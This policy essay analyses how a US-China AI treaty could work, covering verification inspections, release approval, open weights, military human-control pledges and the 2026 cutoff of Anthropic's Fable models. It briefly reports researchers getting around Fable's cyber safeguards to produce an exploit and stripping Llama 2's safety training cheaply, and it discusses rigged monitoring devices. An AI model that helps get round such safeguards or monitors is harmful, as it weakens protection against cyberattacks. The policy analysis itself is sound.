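The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds the United States, Russia and China on the same terms as every other member. Any member may request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. Three-quarters of the convention's executive council can vote to stop an inspection they consider frivolous or abusive.

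The convention protects secrets through "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether banned substances are present, or have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. It must still allow the greatest access it can, given its constitutional duties on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the compliance concern another way, and it may not use these rights to hide a violation.

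Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but in its first 25 years no state requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation. It may reveal what the accuser's spies know and invite a request in return, and the inspection may find nothing. This reluctance weakened the convention in Syria's case, where members did not request a challenge inspection even though the power was designed for such cases. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its account and later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the leading experts on the team examining its declaration.

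An AI treaty could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of visits that require no accusation. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year on those terms. The inspections worked for nearly a decade but stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022, during the war in Ukraine.

In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from routine nuclear inspections, the IAEA approved a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. More than 140 states have since brought it into force. They must declare much more than they did under routine inspections, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. A state may ask for managed access, which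 limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, security arrangements or information that would help others build a bomb. The agency must still be able to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear activity.

The recognised nuclear powers made exceptions for themselves. The American version of the protocol, for example, excludes activities of direct national security significance. An AI treaty would have to bind the countries with the lightest obligations under this regime, so the chemical convention is the better model.

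Some states have resisted even so. Brazil has never signed the protocol, and in 2004 it screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from inspectors, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, without ever ratifying it. In 2020 it kept inspectors out of two suspected sites for months, and when they got in, they found traces of processed uranium. After Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making and later said it could not reconstruct the record. A register of AI chips would be just as vulnerable to a gap in monitoring of a year or two.

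Chemical and nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces. Nerve agents break down into recognisable chemicals, and uranium particles stay in the dust for years. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because a computation leaves almost nothing behind once somebody wipes the memory.

### What governments would still object to

Governments worry most about espionage. Using the neutral data centre would address part of this concern, because rivals would see test results but not model weights. Slow links between pods of chips also help, since inspectors can check the links without seeing any code. But inspectors who visit a data centre would still learn about its layout, guards and power supply, which would help an attacker. Using inspectors from neutral countries and escorting them along set routes would reduce this risk but not remove it.

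Military data centres are harder to check. Exempting them would leave a loophole, but if the treaty includes them, generals will object to telling a rival where their computers are. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting the chips doesn't expose it. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers. A rival could examine the containers before their owner moved them to a secret location with monitoring equipment inside. Nobody has demonstrated this, and it depends entirely on hardware that both militaries trust. For the next few years, a realistic treaty would probably count military chips roughly and leave their use unverified. That would work only if the number of chips were small compared with what a forbidden training run requires.

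Companies will object that inspectors might steal their intellectual property. Congress faced the same objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its 1998 law implementing the convention let companies sue the US government for harm that international inspectors caused, including the disclosure of trade secrets. An AI treaty could include a similar provision, but the right to sue would do little to reassure a company whose model was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be safer to keep inspectors from accessing the most valuable material than to rely on compensation.

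The Fourth Amendment limits the inspections a US president can promise, because it protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches and a treaty cannot override it. The Supreme Court decided in 1978 that safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer turns them away, but that they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they show that the visit follows a neutral plan. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention uses similar warrants. Congress could also make consent to inspection a condition of buying or operating large numbers of AI chips. However, the 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it keeps chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. If China copied both exceptions in an AI treaty, American inspectors could check very little there.

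China would also need to change its laws. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and its secrecy laws go further. But *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA already carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese agencies, and many regard the country's civil nuclear regulation as a success. Those inspections cover civilian facilities that China has offered, so they show that it can host foreign inspectors, but not that it would let them choose which buildings to inspect.

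Each side will also suspect the other of rigging the monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues concede that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They would therefore put the monitoring in simpler devices, which older factories can make and both countries can produce together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further and proposes a design in which neither side has to trust any digital component the other supplies. The design relies on redundant calculations, cross-checks, physical monitoring and analogue parts simple enough to inspect.

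Random selection would add some protection. If one side supplies 100 monitoring devices, ten of them rigged, and the other takes apart 20 at random, it has a 90% chance of picking at least one rigged device. Its engineers would still have to recognise the tampering. It is uncertain whether they would, and more so now that AI systems find flaws that human experts have missed. A supplier can use those systems to hide tampering, just as inspectors can use them to look for it.

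## Restricting the release and military use of advanced systems

Inspectors at a data centre may learn how a rival builds its AI systems, but they learn much less about how it uses them. Governments could agree to require approval before releasing a finished system, to keep the weights of the most dangerous models unpublished, or to ban particular uses, such as letting a model decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A state that accepts such a limit keeps the system it has built, but it knows exactly what it is giving up, which can make the concession harder to defend at home than a ceiling on systems that have not been built yet.

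| Limit | What triggers the duty | Who gives clearance | Can anyone reverse a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A covered model is about to reach its first outside user | Probably the developer's own government | Mostly, while the developer still hosts the model |
| No publication of dangerous weights | A developer wants to publish a model near or above an agreed danger level | The same government, perhaps after consulting others | No |
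| Ban on a use | Someone puts a model to the forbidden use | Nobody, since each state polices itself | Sometimes, but not after a missile launch |

### Approval before release

China already has a form of pre-release approval. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although much of the assessment concerns political content. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release a model. The United States has no general licensing law. An international duty to get approval before release would therefore require more new law in the United States than in China. China would still have to extend its checks to cover whether a model can help build a weapon, and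 to include models that Chinese companies publish for use worldwide.

A drafter has to define release as well as the models covered. A clause might read:

*No developer on a party's territory shall give anyone outside its own testing staff access to a covered model until that party's regulator has certified that the model is below each agreed danger level. The party shall send the certificate to the other parties at least 14 days before access begins.*

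This wording treats the armed forces as outsiders so that a defence ministry cannot use a model before testing is finished. Many governments would insist on a military exemption. But then, whenever a regulator refused to clear a model, rivals would suspect that the country's armed forces were already using it.

The clause leaves certification to the developer's own government, much as in civil aviation. Under the Chicago Convention, countries generally accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the issuing state meets agreed minimum standards. That trust broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. Chinese airlines did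 not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, more than two years after American regulators had cleared it. An AI agreement could also let each state refuse a certified foreign model, but refusing it would not protect the state from someone who used the model to attack it from abroad.

Requiring a rival's consent would give more protection, but no leading government is likely to accept it. If the closest competitor trails by three months and can delay each release by 60 days, the delay alone can erase two-thirds of the lead.

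No test can prove a model harmless, so whether it can be released often depends on who has to prove what. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, a joint text by Chinese and Western scientists, puts the burden of proof on developers. They would have to show convincingly that a model will not cross agreed lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. No developer can yet offer such a proof for a frontier model, so a regulator that required one would block every frontier release.

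From 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless officials objected. In 1960 and 1961 the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. Congress then required officials to approve every new drug before it could be sold. Governments would probably find automatic clearance of AI models easier to accept in a treaty, but a regulator short of staff or evidence would then clear dangerous models by default.

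If a regulator wrongly clears a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off within minutes. This prevents further harm but does not undo earlier harm, such as the theft of passwords.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network, where Meta could not recall them. Safeguards built into a model offer little protection once people have the weights. Later that year Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

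Regulators should be much stricter about publishing a model's weights than about letting its developer host it. Suppose a dangerous model does the same harm each day it is available. If its developer hosts it and takes ten days to notice the problem, it does ten days' harm. If the weights are public and defenders need 400 days to fix the software it attacks, it does 40 times as much. On these figures, a regulator willing to accept a 4% chance of having missed the danger in a hosted model should accept only a 0.1% chance for an open-weight one.

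The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap to the most capable systems is larger, because developers have stronger models they have not released.

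An agreement that ignored open weights would leak at about that speed. Suppose the United States and China require approval only for hosted models, and on 1 March 2027 an American regulator refuses to clear one because it can break into well-defended networks. If the gap stays the same, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by September or October. The approval process could itself narrow the gap. If it delays every closed model by two months and open-weight models need no approval, a three-month gap shrinks to one. (The effect would be smaller if open-weight developers rely on distilling the closed models, since they would have to wait too.)

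Including open weights would mean asking Chinese developers to give up something they value highly. A company short of chips can't serve hundreds of millions of foreign users from its own data centres, but it can let them run its model in other data centres. American policy strengthens this incentive. AsiaOne reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Free models also push down American companies' prices and attract users who would hesitate to send their data to China. Beijing gains influence when other countries build on Chinese technology. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, based a 2025 version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

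Many other governments like open weights because they can examine the model and run it on their own machines, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September that countries should build the capacity to audit AI models instead of depending on a few private companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Even Washington is divided, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open-weight models on the grounds that they have geostrategic value.

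A single release defeats a restriction on publishing model weights. If five capable developers remain outside the agreement, and each has a one-in-five chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With only two outside, it falls to 36%. Chinese participation therefore matters a great deal, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a ban was meant to protect America's technological lead. In an interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said people were using them in cyberattacks, and presented that lead as the best defence.

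A narrow ban has the best chance of winning Chinese support:

*No party shall permit publication of the weights of a model that exceeds the agreed danger level for biological weapons or cyberattack. A developer may publish any other covered model once it has been in hosted service for 180 days without a serious incident.*

Developers could still publish most models, and the 180 days would give defenders time to repair the flaws a new model finds. Developers may also be able to keep some models below the biological danger level. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, but it could still use such information when a question supplied it. This approach is less promising against cyberattacks, because a model that writes and repairs software well has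 already learned much of what an attacker needs. As ordinary models improve at programming, more of them will exceed the cyber danger level, so a ban that covers few models when states sign it could cover most leading models a few years later.

If a state publishes model weights that it promised to withhold, other states will notice immediately. But they cannot undo the release, and the government responsible may blame a thief or a disgruntled employee. The agreement therefore also needs to require states to guard such weights.

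### Human control of military decisions

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout also says that both stressed prudent and responsible development of military AI. An official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn.

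Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He called it a basic principle to build on and said he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). When asked, he said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances that it would carry out the agreement.

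The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which may be why China could accept it. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had refused to sign a text on military AI that called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. American policy had used similar words since 2022. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists other places where armed forces could use AI, including early warning, command and control, and the systems that deliver the weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Under the Lima statement, AI could be used both to detect missiles and to judge whether an alarm was real, as long as a human still gave the order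 to fire.

The 2026 understanding is broader but rests on much weaker evidence. On 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is super intelligence). He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later described the agreement as covering the launch of a "major military operation". A promise about any military decision is far stricter than one about major operations. Bessent is also Treasury secretary and has no authority over the armed forces.

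Beijing's wording does not match any of these versions. Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but its account does not mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows, so its reappearance is poor evidence of a new agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding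 would work.

Bessent may still have described the conversation correctly, since official summaries leave things out. But neither the 2024 text nor the accounts of the 2026 meeting define human control, involvement, a military decision or a major action. The missing definitions would decide most real cases:

| Case | 2024 statement | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
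| A model orders a nuclear launch | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A model reports a nuclear attack, and a president has minutes to respond | Permitted | Permitted, unless the warning itself counts as a decision | Permitted |
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile without asking the crew | Not covered | Breach | Permitted |
| An officer approves a model's bombing targets in 20 seconds each | Not covered | Depends on what counts as involvement | Depends on what counts as autonomous |
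| An agent shuts down an enemy's power grid on its own initiative | Not covered | Breach | Depends on what counts as major |

The American Phalanx, a ship's gun, has had an automatic mode since 1980 because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. A literal reading of "any military decisions" would ban equipment that the US Navy has relied on for decades, which suggests that Washington did not mean it literally. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers using a targeting system called Lavender approved targets in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputed the account, but the case shows why a promise of human involvement needs a standard for how much time and information the human must have.

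Wider diplomatic efforts have produced little more. The United States and China both supported the call to action on responsible military AI that the Government of the Netherlands announced after the first international summit on the subject in 2023. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the sentence announcing the dialogue doesn't mention AI. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

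### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, called for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. SpaceDaily reported that the examples given at the launch included putting AI in command of nuclear arsenals or lethal autonomous weapons, and using it for mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks or the impersonation of people. Their statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now has over 300 individual signatories and asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

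The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It has since added to its published examples sexual images of children, the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The last example is directly relevant to open weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models, signed the call, although the organisers caution that the examples may not reflect every signatory's views.

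Several examples would be difficult to turn into rules. Persuasive ability, for instance, increases gradually, with no obvious point at which to forbid it. The organisers also overstate existing agreement when they write that the United States and China have already accepted the nuclear principle. The organisers' version covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which the two countries' Lima statement leaves out. The organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, but the text is a recommendation, and China still runs an enormous network of surveillance cameras. The European Union's AI Act is binding and has banned social scoring and some manipulative systems since February 2025, but it exempts military and national security uses.

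With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September 2026. Later that month, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks. Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal from Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, with a timetable that runs almost a year past the campaign's.

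Trump's position leaves a little room for agreement. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), but on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails with China. A short list of prohibitions agreed between the two governments seems more achievable than the global treaty the campaign wants.

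### Military exceptions

Armed forces have practical reasons to resist precise rules. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target when jamming cuts off the operator. A rule requiring a human to stay in control until impact would make those drones useless against an enemy with good jammers.

Governments also write definitions that exempt their own weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition had several criteria, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would be exempt. Each government can see the other's exception and fears that giving up its own would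 put it at a disadvantage.

Negotiators could narrow the gap by agreeing on cases like those in the table before debating general definitions. Both navies want automatic missile defence, so explicitly exempting it would require little concession from either side. Agreeing on offensive cyber operations would be harder because neither government likes to admit what it does.

### Bans on use and bans on possession

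A ban on using a weapon or system still lets a state keep it in case others break the rules. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Other states could usually learn of a breach only after an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention also banned possession, which gave inspectors stockpiles they could count, and by 2023 its members had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

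Possession of physical weapons is easier to check than their use, but both are harder to check for AI. A state that promises to delete a model can keep a copy on a portable drive, and no inspector can prove that none exists. Inspectors can count the many chips needed to run the model for thousands of users at once, but a small team of hackers needs only a few. A ban on use is even harder to check, because an order looks the same to outsiders whether an officer or a model wrote it.

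In the earlier example, a government loses 30 if others catch it cheating. With a 5% chance of detection, it still benefits on average from cheating whenever the gain exceeds 30 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.6. A ban on use can therefore survive only where states have little to gain from breaking it.

The nuclear pledge may meet that condition, because few leaders want to hand the decision to launch to anyone else. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for launching its missiles if an attack killed the leadership. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, so the Soviet government kept humans in control without foreign pressure. That restraint could weaken if faster missiles left leaders too little time to decide.

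Secret cyberattacks offer a government much larger gains, and victims often cannot prove who attacked them, so banning governments from using AI for such attacks would probably change little. A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable hacking models would keep those models from criminals and from states that cannot build their own, but it would not restrain the governments that hold them.

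## Controlling foreign access and offering access in return

If developers stop publishing the weights of the strongest models, most countries will be able to use those models only as a service from someone else's data centre, and the operator or its government can end that service at any time. Under an access arrangement, the supplier state gives up its right to cut others off at will, and the recipients accept conditions on how they use the models, whom they pass them to, or what they develop themselves.

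A supplier that makes this promise loses a means of diplomatic pressure and may lose time in a real emergency. What recipients lose depends on the condition. Promising not to resell access to sanctioned companies is a small concession. Letting the supplier monitor for misuse may reveal what ministries and companies ask the model. Giving up frontier development is the largest concession, because the supplier could end the service within hours and the country would need years to rebuild the research teams it had disbanded.

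Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes terms that stop short of that last condition. Washington would tell allies what determines the level of capability they receive, when it may restrict their access, and what protects them from abruptly losing it. Allies with access to better models would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on onward transfer. America's allies had no such terms in June 2026.

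### The Fable and Mythos order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

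Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result,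 though it says the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

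It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

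Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

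In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

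Washington therefore kept every power it had used. Anthropic made its commitments only to the US government, so foreign governments got the service back without any promise that it would continue. The next cutoff could also be easier to order. In June millions of Americans lost the model too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can tell foreign users from Americans next time, Washington could cut off only the foreigners.

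### How other governments reacted

Politicians from rival parties in Europe drew much the same conclusion within a day. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected their statements. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that a country that does not control its models and computing power has infrastructure "that others can unplug". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted his access to Fable restored and called for the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models.

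The following week, on 15 June, the liberal group Renew Europe strongly condemned the decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). The group had requested a European Parliament debate on technological sovereignty, scheduled for the next day. On 16 June, two members of the Dutch parliament proposed a motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), arguing that the availability of AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. The motion asked the government to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for building frontier models. The European Commission said measures like the suspension must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder.

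Allies also tried to negotiate. Britain reportedly asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). At the G7 summit in France on 15–17 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access was in both sides' "mutual interest" (The National, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), but reached no firm agreement. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside it.

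The order was meant as a safety measure, but many foreign politicians took it as an argument for building their own systems. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity. He is probably right about the motive, because the order hit American customers too. But a country that depends on the service still has to plan for what the supplier can do, regardless of intent.

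It is harder to say how much the order changed what governments build. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts some 46 countries with public money in about 135 sovereign AI projects, and most of that effort must predate June. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, a British consortium including BAE Systems and Thales announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model at about the same time as the order. Such projects take longer than a few days to arrange, however. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, expects the distrust to last. After those leaks, the European Union's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

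In late June, while the order was in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Kerry says its declaration is the work of 24 governments and includes efforts to partner on "strategic stacks", the layers of technology from chips to models. Joining did not give the Europeans access to Mythos. On 1 July a Commission spokesman was still looking forward to talks with Anthropic about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A fairer exchange would link membership to access, because some partners have a lot to offer. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

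A simple calculation shows why one short cutoff can matter so much. Suppose a foreign service is worth 100 a year to a country, the best home-grown alternative is worth 70, and a sudden cutoff does damage of 200. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff each year, relying on the foreign service is better while

100 − 200*p* > 70

which means while *p* is below 15%. A government that put the chance at 5% before June and at 20% afterwards would now choose the weaker model. It can be brought back in two ways. A credible guarantee lowers *p*, while a fallback that halves the damage raises the break-even point to 30%.

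### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known exchange of restraint for access is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament, and all parties undertook in Article IV to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article IV also affirms each party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that it respects the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons.

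Article IV sets no quantities, prices or dates, and no outside body can order a reluctant supplier to deliver. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. The inspections that recipients accept are specified far more precisely.

The main nuclear exporters tightened their terms after India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, in guidelines published in 1978, agreed to exercise restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Developing countries had no say in these rules. At the treaty's review conferences, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, regularly complains of undue restrictions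 on peaceful exports.

Three other grievances make the bargain look worse to them. The IAEA funds inspections mainly from its members' compulsory contributions, but most technical assistance from voluntary ones. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, so a country that had never joined the treaty and had built the bomb could buy reactors and fuel. Access has also depended on politics. West German builders abandoned Iran's Bushehr reactor after the 1979 revolution, the United States spent years discouraging anyone from finishing it, and Russia connected it to the grid only in 2011.

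Suppliers reply that Article IV never entitled anyone to enrichment plants, and that the right it affirms depends on keeping the treaty's other promises. They can also point to the agency's help with cancer treatment, farming and water in around 150 countries. Many poor states would not have bought reactors anyway, because reactors are expensive and need a large, stable grid. There is also some support for the suppliers' caution. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although later researchers have disputed how strong the link is. A state could also build up a civilian programme under Article IV and then leave the treaty.

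An AI version of the bargain would be harder to keep in some ways. A country that has bought a reactor owns it and can store several years of fuel, but a country that relies on a hosted model can't stockpile its answers and loses access as soon as the supplier cuts it off. Nuclear suppliers can also sell a power reactor without selling an enrichment plant, whereas the skills that make a model useful to a software company also make it useful to an attacker. A general promise of "the fullest possible" access to AI would probably shrink in the same way, with the suppliers writing the exceptions.

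### Four ways to make access dependable

Researchers who told The Decoder that June was a wake-up call disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A country has at least four options and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What participants cede | How it could fail |
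|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed service | Customers, perhaps with subsidies for poorer states | The supplier's power to cut off; some of the recipients' control over use and resale | The supplier invokes a security exception |
| Pooled regional compute | Governments in the region | First call on their own machines | Chip sales stop, or members quarrel over machine time |
| Funded open models | Sponsoring governments | The sponsors' control over the model after release | The models fall behind or become too dangerous to publish |
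| Joint development | Members, roughly in proportion to their means | Separate national programmes and sole control of the result | Money and decisions come too slowly |

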